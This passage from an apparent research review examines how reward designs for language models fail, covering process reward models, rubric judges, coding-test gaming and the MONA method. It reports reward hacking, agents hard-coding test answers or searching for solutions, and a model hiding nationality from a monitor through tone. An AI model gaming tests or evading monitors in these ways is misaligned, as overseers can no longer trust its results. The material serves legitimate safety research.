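Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for the small model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. More than two thirds of the small model's gain comes from one benchmark, the AMC, where its accuracy rose from 15% to 28%.

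They also scored the trained models' answers to especially hard problems with a second PRM that wasn't used in training. The solver trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 on the PRM it was trained against and 0.03 on the second. The *VeriGate* solver averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both solvers got under 2% of the answers right, so this doesn't show that *VeriGate* solves such problems. But a wide gap between two scorers is a useful warning sign that a solver is exploiting one of them.

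For some tasks, the outcome check is itself unreliable. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) collected 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard to compare automatically. The strictest rule-based checker almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it accepted only 10% of the right ones. The best rule-based checker accepted 68% of the right ones. A learned reward model with a low threshold accepted 92% of the right answers, but also 46% of the wrong ones.

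In HERO, the checker's verdict sets the range of the reward, and the reward model's score sets the position within that range. Rejected answers get a reward between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and accepted ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, every accepted answer scores at least 0.9 and every rejected one at most 0.1. Accepted answers are guaranteed to score above rejected ones only if $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1. The reward model scores whole answers, but the same construction would work with a combined step score.

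On hard-to-verify problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 66.3% with HERO, 57.1% with the checker alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. However, keeping the reward model's scores within a narrow band does not always limit their influence on training. If all answers to a problem fail the check, only the reward model's scores distinguish them. GRPO in its basic form divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a spread of 0.1 produces updates as large as a spread of 1.

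### What step scores add to a reliable outcome check

HERO's gain shows that learned scores can make up for an outcome check that misses right answers. It is weaker evidence that they help when the check is good. Three of the other experiments compare an outcome reward with and without step scores:

| Experiment | Outcome reward only | With step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2-1.5B, MATH | 30.6% | 31.4% |
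| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, 1.5B, six benchmarks | 24.8% | 27.8% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, 7B, six benchmarks | 42.0% | 43.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B, six benchmarks | 43.7% | 49.7% |

Step scores seem to help, but usually only slightly, and only after a repair that stops them from outweighing the reward for a correct answer. In the six models Gao and colleagues tested, the effect on MATH with both repairs ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9 when the model wrote its most likely tokens. When it sampled, gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points. All the solvers in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer and were trained on mathematics.

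A trained PRM also takes less compute to run than Singh and colleagues' dense reward, because it processes the solution once and samples no continuations. But someone has to train the PRM first, and perhaps retrain it when the solver learns to exploit a weakness.

Nearly all of these comparisons count right answers, so they can't show whether step scores also make the reasoning sounder.

If the only goal is right answers, the case for step scores is strongest on problems that a model never solves, because the model learns nothing from an outcome reward there. But PRMs are least reliable on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues compared PRM scores with answer correctness on three problem sets. The two agreed reasonably well on MATH-500, less well on math olympiad problems, and worst on DAPO-MATH, where the small Qwen model failed every attempt on 83% of the problems and many correct solutions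 got low scores.

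## Rubrics that break quality into many written criteria

A rubric splits the objective into criteria written in plain words, and a judge only has to decide whether an answer meets each one. A process reward model instead gives each step a number, which doesn't show what the step did well or badly. Rubrics are therefore the most direct test of whether finer rewards specify a goal more precisely.

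Most training rubrics apply to a single prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which reports experiments on medicine, science, writing and dialogue, includes a prompt from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric for that prompt has 32 criteria whose weights add up to 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, avoiding a single definitive diagnosis earns 9, and mentioning that the pain followed a car accident earns 8.

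### From a checklist to a reward

For each criterion $i$, the judge returns a verdict $s_i$, which is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The standard reward is a weighted sum:

$$R=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and clipping keeps the reward between 0 and 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for each fault avoided, rather than subtracting for each fault committed. The two versions differ only by a constant and a scale factor, which GRPO removes, so a model learns the same from either unless the clipping takes effect.

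Rubrics work for tasks that have no automatic check, such as giving medical advice or summarizing a research field. They are also easier to correct than a learned reward model, because if a trained model starts doing something unwanted, the designer can find and rewrite the criterion that rewarded it.

Rubrics can also produce large gains. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with the weighted sum raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, with a separate training run for each domain. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 44.0 to 50.4. The smaller model gained most on writing and research questions, which the benchmarks also grade with written criteria, but lost 2.6 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam.

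### Judges that credit unmet criteria

A rubric reward can mislead because the judge applies the criteria wrongly or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two causes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They then compared the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

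Every 25 training iterations, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share all three stronger models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. These are cautious estimates, since a credit did not count as wrong if even one of the three models agreed with it.

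The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming two of three required items. In the second, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made. In the third, the answer included a statement on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The mix was nearly the same for both judges and throughout training, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors of this kind.

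In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested directly whether credit depends on the required content. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements unrelated to the criterion, the judges credited 93.1% and 95.0%. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but the judges' decisions evidently depended largely on the general character of the answer.

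Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{rubric}}\big],$$

where each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write, unprompted, what it would write with the rubric in view. It tracked the stronger judges' scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge it peaked in mid-training, at about the time those scores stopped rising, while the training reward continued to climb. However, it measures only how far the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself.

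### Answers that satisfy the rubric and get worse

Training with a stronger judge did not remove the gap between rubric scores and judgments of overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong medical judge. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but chose the earlier answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

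On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics barely measured these losses. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier for a rubric writer to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

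*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same kind of reversal with different models and judges. The researchers used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They measured coverage with the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. They measured appropriateness with a separate set of criteria on which physicians agreed, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In repeated runs, most of the drop came within the first 50 of 300 steps.

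After training, the model wrote about four times as much. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case. One required the answer not to bury an emergency referral in a lot of text.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both measures, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.65 among the physicians themselves. Another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores for appropriateness but found a similar fall, from 33.7 to 14.4. Without a rubric, both judges also preferred the untrained medical model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a consistent preference.

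### Why a sum favours cheap criteria

Under a weighted sum, the reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. In the car-accident rubric, repeating the patient's statement that the pain followed an accident earns almost as much reward as listing urgent warning signs. The model doesn't have the rubric, so it can also raise its expected reward by mentioning anything that might be on it, because an extra statement that matches no criterion usually isn't penalized.

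The researchers saw this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared the weighted sum with three other scoring methods: one that groups the same criteria and counts a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it, one in which the judge gives a single score for the whole checklist, and their own method, ProRubric.

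| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, a model can drop its most important advice, name one more item and come out about 6 points ahead.

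Grouping changes which improvements pay. Suppose four criteria carry 10% of the weight each. The model meets three easy ones 90% of the time and a critical one 10% of the time, independently of one another. Under a sum, raising any of these chances by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected reward. If all four must hold together, raising the chance of an easy one adds

$$0.4\times0.9\times0.9\times0.1\times0.1\approx0.003,$$

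while raising the chance of the critical one adds $0.4\times0.9^3\times0.1\approx0.029$, about nine times as much.

An answer that meets every criterion gets full marks under both the summed and the grouped reward. If such an answer exists, the two rewards share a best policy and differ only in how they rank imperfect answers. But a small model gives mostly imperfect answers, so this ranking largely determines what it learns.

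ProRubric divides each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. The four groups for the car-accident rubric are recognising an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the tests to expect, and communicating clearly. A language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a clause stating what makes an answer fail it. For example, an answer fails the first group if it doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. The judge then gives one verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts.

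All-or-nothing verdicts aren't essential, since a version with partial credit for each group of criteria did about as well. Merging all the criteria into a single group led to similar appropriateness but lower coverage. In that version, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compares, so the model learned nothing from those sets.

### Missing criteria or additive scoring?

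Mahmoud and colleagues blame the reversal on what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the sum. The second set of experiments helps to test both explanations, because the researchers also tried adding a single criterion to every checklist. It required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. These are the medical results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs for each reward:

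| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the same checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
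| ProRubric plus one criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum recovered 8.2. ProRubric and the extra criterion together recovered 17.1, slightly less than the 19.0-point sum of their separate gains. The two faults therefore seem largely distinct, and fixing both still leaves the model well below its starting point.

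Length alone doesn't explain the collapse, because halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but barely helped. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, along with some smaller weight changes, didn't help at all.

Some of these comparisons favour one explanation more than they should. The extra criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria test, and it carried about a fifth of the total weight in a rubric with four groups. On the other side, the overall score is weaker evidence against adding up criterion scores than it looks, because a judge who considers the whole answer can mark it down for faults that no criterion mentions. In the editing test, the overall score fell by 4.5 points when an answer recommended a needless test, although the checklist had no item against it. ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements. Grouping the criteria without changing them is the fairest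 test of adding up scores, and it gives the smallest gain of the three.

An independent experiment points more strongly to missing criteria. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, observe that a checklist measures recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. It doesn't measure precision, the share of the answer that deserves to be there. They split each answer into sentences and counted a sentence as good only if it was factually correct and contributed enough to meeting the criteria. Their reward, called FORK, is a harmonic mean of the two. In its simplest form it is

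$$R=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

An answer with a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.2 has the same plain average as one with a recall of 0.3 and a precision of 0.4. The harmonic mean is higher for the second, more balanced answer (0.34) than for the first (0.29).

Ryu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same collection of medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one:

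| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Plus two criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| More weight on faults to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% |
| New criteria at every training step | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

Adding criteria to the sum hardly helped here, but this is weaker evidence against adding than it first seems. One of the two added criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary, so an answer failed it whether it contained one needless sentence or fifty. A model can't learn to write less from a criterion that all its answers fail. FORK's precision score, by contrast, rises a little with each needless sentence the model leaves out.

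Ryu and colleagues also tried an additive score, the plain average of precision and recall. Precision reached 55.3%, above the untrained model's level, but recall was only 26.2%. Additive scoring can therefore stop the padding if the missing quality has enough weight and earns partial credit. The harmonic mean mainly helped the model keep more of the required content.

Together, the medical results suggest that the lack of an effective penalty for unneeded or false material causes more of the harm than summing the scores does, and that summing makes this gap easier to exploit. Even with a complete checklist, a sum is wrong wherever the objective isn't additive. For example, no amount of advice about drinking water makes up for missing an emergency.

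### Other ways to combine the verdicts

Some aggregation methods let a few criteria overrule the rest. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria against known forms of reward hacking and multiplies the ordinary reward by their verdicts:

$$R_{\text{veto}}=R\prod_{r\in\text{resist}}s_r.$$

If an answer violates any of these criteria, its reward is zero however well it does on the others. A known exploit then earns no reward, but only if the judge detects it.

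Even an ordinary sum may not weight criteria as its designer intended. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give continuous scores based on how much more likely they are to answer "yes" than "no". Let $w_k$ be the weight the designer assigns to criterion $k$, and $\Delta_k$ the average difference between a judge's scores for answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't. The criterion's real influence is $w_k\Delta_k$. If a judge separates good answers from bad ones by 30 points on one criterion and by 10 on another, the first counts three times as much even when the designer gives them equal weights.

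Rescaling the scores to remove this imbalance made the rankings worse. On one dataset, the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small difference magnifies the judge's random errors. Capping how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers worked better.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model of the kind used to score exams. The model estimates a single underlying quality from the pattern of verdicts, giving more influence to criteria that separate strong answers from weak ones. This improved results on hard medical and science criteria by 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO. But the method assumes that all the criteria reflect the same quality, which is doubtful for answers like those Mahmoud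 and colleagues examined, where completeness rose as conciseness and correctness fell.

### Dropping criteria at random

Over many training steps, a model can find the weaknesses of a fixed checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore leave out a random share of the criteria at each step. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same reduced checklist, so the rewards remain comparable.

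They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on full medical rubrics, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. These are the stronger judge's scores, with the later ones averaged over steps 400 to 600:

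| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, later | Science, best | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Since the peak scores are similar with and without dropout, a designer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout. But finding the peak requires a stronger judge, which in this case cost about 20 times as much per token.

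Dropout barely changes what the reward favours on average. With equal weights, the average score over random subsets of a fixed size equals the score on the full checklist, but dropout makes individual scores noisier. If an answer beats the others only because of one criterion, it loses its advantage whenever that criterion is dropped, while an answer that is better on many criteria keeps most of its lead. Dropout can therefore make narrow tricks harder to learn, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The stronger judge also graded with rubrics, so its scores provide little evidence about faults that the rubrics don't mention.

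Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the requirement half the time, and it outperformed independent dropout in both domains and at every model size. But when 60% of the criteria were dropped, the later medical score was 0.5 points lower than without dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most led to an even lower score, 27.0%, perhaps because it increased the pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

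### Rewriting the rubric

Fixed rubrics also become less informative as a model improves. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes this problem as inevitable. If every answer in a group meets a criterion, the criterion adds the same amount to each reward, and GRPO cancels that amount when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

One response is to keep adding criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a method called OnlineRubrics, in which a strong language model compares pairs of answers at every step, writes criteria that capture the differences, and adds them to a growing list. OnlineRubrics reached a win rate of only 10.6% in the medical test by Ryu and colleagues. On HealthBench, it raised the win rate from 7.1% to 22.1%, but the judge still usually preferred the untrained model.

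In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace a rubric criterion only when every current answer fully satisfies it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and compared new criteria that reward a desirable quality with ones that penalise a flaw seen in the current answers. Penalising flaws worked best, with an average score of 75.8, compared with 74.0 for rewarding qualities and 72.0 for fixed rubrics. The scripts still largely met the replaced criteria. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, which may have inflated the gain, but people who compared the scripts blind also preferred those from training with revised rubrics. Revising rubrics doesn't always help, since two other methods of doing so scored slightly below their fixed counterparts.

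Fan and Yoon revise rubrics between stages of training to reduce the false credit they found in their deletion test. They clarify vague criteria and shift weight towards the types of criteria the model fails most often. For each criterion, the judge also scores whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions with known answers, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than after training with a fixed judge. This is useful evidence because the test doesn't rely on a rubric judge. However, the reward also included multiple-choice questions that a second model had to answer from the trained model's text, so the revised rubrics may not explain the whole gain.

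A designer can also look for gaps before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write answers that pass every criterion but fail the task, then revises the rubric to catch them. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. After up to seven rounds of attack and repair, the rubrics gave the best training results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can find only the gaps that the attacking model's answers expose, and a trained policy may discover others.

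### Where quality didn't collapse

The fall in medicine was the largest of the four domains in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The researchers graded answers in each domain on the same four general criteria: addressing the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, avoiding needless material and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. These are the changes from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, in points:

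| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Part of the difference comes from what the rubrics reward. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as much as adding real but unrequested content. In writing and science, naming an item earned no detectable credit. Science criteria often required a derivation, so mentioning a term couldn't satisfy them.

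Whether the science answers got worse depends on how much a reader values completeness. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer in about 90% of the pairs where its choice was consistent. The trained answers covered more and repeated themselves more. A reader of a literature survey may want that breadth, and ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on research questions.

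The writing results are clearer, since both judges preferred the trained model in nearly every decided pair. Tian and colleagues also found that training with fixed rubrics improved script writing. Scores rose from 63.7 before training to 72.8 with one shared rubric for each type of video. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used rubrics based on expert knowledge to improve a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. Compared with rewards based on retrieval alone, the rubrics raised answer quality from 0.743 to 0.755 in one setting and from 0.753 to 0.762 in another. Two judges from different model families, neither of which used the rubric, also preferred the rubric-trained versions. The gains are small but in the same direction as the reward.

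Nobody has yet shown why the collapse doesn't occur in writing. The writing rubrics also reward correct material that no criterion requires, and in the editing test, adding such material made answers more redundant, as it did in medicine. The domains differ in both their tasks and their rubrics, and four domains are too few to tell which difference matters.

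## Step-by-step approval when the outcome check can be gamed

Designers turn to rubrics when a task has no automatic check. Programming usually has one, since a computer can run the finished code against tests. But if an agent can pass the tests without doing the task, an outcome reward teaches it to pass them that way. Feedback on how the agent works may then be safer than feedback on its results.

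### Passing the tests without doing the task

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, eventually hacked the reward in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another set of tasks. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have drawn its attention to bypassing the function and made that easier to do. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

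*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test might need both in one query. The specification required such combinations, so a program that followed it should pass both sets of tests.

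Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three ways of searching for a solution. The largest gap was 21 points among projects whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with over 25,000. More rounds of refinement didn't reliably close the gap.

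Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which is too strong. One agent clearly gamed the tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. But an agent that builds each feature in good faith and can't make the features work together also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Such failures would explain why stronger models had smaller gaps, even though Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more.

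*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) looked for another kind of gaming, in which an agent searches for an existing answer instead of working one out. Gui took hard tasks from three large open-source projects, removed the later fixes from the project files and cut off the internet, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model searched anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled.

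These were attempts, not successes, and some may have been innocent. For example, Gui counts searches of installed software, but a few tasks concern packages or missing header files, which might call for such a search. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that had accidentally left the answer in place. That is plausible, since an outcome reward there would reinforce searching and copying, but the experiment can't confirm it because it involved no training.

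### The case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued in 2022 for supervising how a system works rather than its results. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, a designer could train an AI business adviser on whether each decision looks sound to a supervisor beforehand, rather than on the profits that follow.

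If profits never enter the reward, the adviser gains nothing by falsifying them. But this protection works only if each action is credited solely with the reward for its own step. If the adviser tampers with the accounts on Monday and Friday's inflated profits add anything to the credit for that action, training reinforces the tampering.

Supervising the process also works when no outcome is available in time, as when forecasting a policy's effects over thirty years. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) adds that a forecast is only as good as the evidence and reasoning behind it. A model trained only to make its forecasts look good may get worse in the ways that are hardest to measure.

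Reppert and colleagues, who also worked at Ought, tried the approach on questions about scientific papers. To find out which placebo a medical trial used, for example, their program located the relevant passage and then extracted the answer. When an answer was wrong, a developer looked for the step that had failed and rewrote it or split it further. On new papers, accuracy rose from 25% with a simpler program to 65% for the placebo question, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had adhered to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing research.

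A program made of readable steps can therefore become much more accurate and stay readable. But nobody trained a model to maximise approval of the steps, so the experiment doesn't test whether such approval can be gamed. The developers also used the correct answers to decide which steps to fix.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expect commercial pressure to favor training on outcomes, because a company can almost always improve a chosen metric by training all the steps together on the final result. After that training, a step may no longer do what its label suggests. A reader of Ought's post also objected that limited human supervision may be better used to specify the outcome. *SpecBench* gives this some support, since its hidden tests caught failures that the visible tests missed. However, once a developer rewards agents for passing the hidden tests, the agents have an incentive to game those tests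 too.

### How MONA separates a step from later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes a step, such as writing a set of tests.
2. An overseer, which may be a person or a model, forecasts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows. This forecast becomes the approval reward $r^A$.
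3. The training algorithm adds any immediate reward $r^I$ and adjusts the probability of that step using this sum alone.
4. The agent takes its next step, and the algorithm treats it in the same way.

The two methods therefore give the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ credit for different things:

$$\text{ordinary training: }\ \sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j),\qquad \text{MONA: }\ r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

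Suppose an agent writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code and receives a reward equal to the share of those tests the code passes. The overseer also scores the tests for correctness, and this score is multiplied by 0.1. Thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, but the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they give a total reward of $0.09+1=1.09$, compared with $0.09+0.6=0.69$ for thorough tests. MONA leaves the code's reward out when training the test-writing step, so both kinds of test give 0.09 and the agent has no incentive to choose trivial ones, even though the overseer can't tell the difference.

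An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, because the overseer's forecast covers the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds a best policy if the forecast equals the value of the next state under the best policy. The agent then needs to look only one step ahead, as it does with the ideal potential in the corridor. If the forecast instead equals the value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

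Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even if that policy games the reward, whereas MONA is meant to change the best policy whenever it depends on a manipulation the overseer wouldn't have approved.

### Three test environments

In each main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA, including those for individual steps. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

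The first environment was the programming task just described, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer; otherwise it would have solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

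In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not change its score.

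This is good evidence that a model can learn to pass itself hidden information, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused it to do so. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality increased the reward. The ordinarily trained model still conveyed nationality through tone instead of mentioning it openly.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

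Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took these rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The forecasts in this environment came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so the results apply to a nearly perfect overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the forecasts, the agent did the task less reliably. Letting it count rewards from a few later steps restored good performance without hacking, but counting too many brought the hacking back. In another experiment, they applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera, and training removed the habit, so the method can also remove a learned trick as well as steer an agent away from discovering it.

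### Step rewards on top of an outcome reward

The ordinarily trained agents also received feedback on their steps, but they still gamed the outcome. Adding step rewards to an outcome reward encourages an agent to look good at each step and to score well at the end by any means. In the example with the two sets of tests, the trivial tests earn 0.4 more in total. A penalty larger than that would remove the incentive, but the overseer would have to recognise trivial tests to apply it.

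Approval also stops protecting against gaming if it depends on what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by whether a fixed copy of the model made the rewarded decision after reading it. The trained model learned to write summaries whose tone nudged the copy towards that decision, and nationality again influenced the decisions. The automatic step labels in *Math-Shepherd* similarly depend on sampled continuations, so MONA can't use them as approval.

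Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible approval rewards. In one of the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task themselves and approves a step only if it would help them do so. This rules out many good plans, so Farquhar and colleagues expect overseers will often do better to judge whether the step would help the agent, assuming the agent carries on. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the coded nationality and bet on a high reward without mentioning the code. If the overseer waits for the real result and rewards the step accordingly, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

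### What an overseer can miss

MONA does not prevent gaming that fits within one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output, and some models did so until a penalty on long code removed the advantage. Rewarding such code is the same kind of mistake as a process reward model giving top marks to an empty opening sentence, or a rubric judge crediting missing content. The agent still has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is, especially if the overseer lets it argue for the step.

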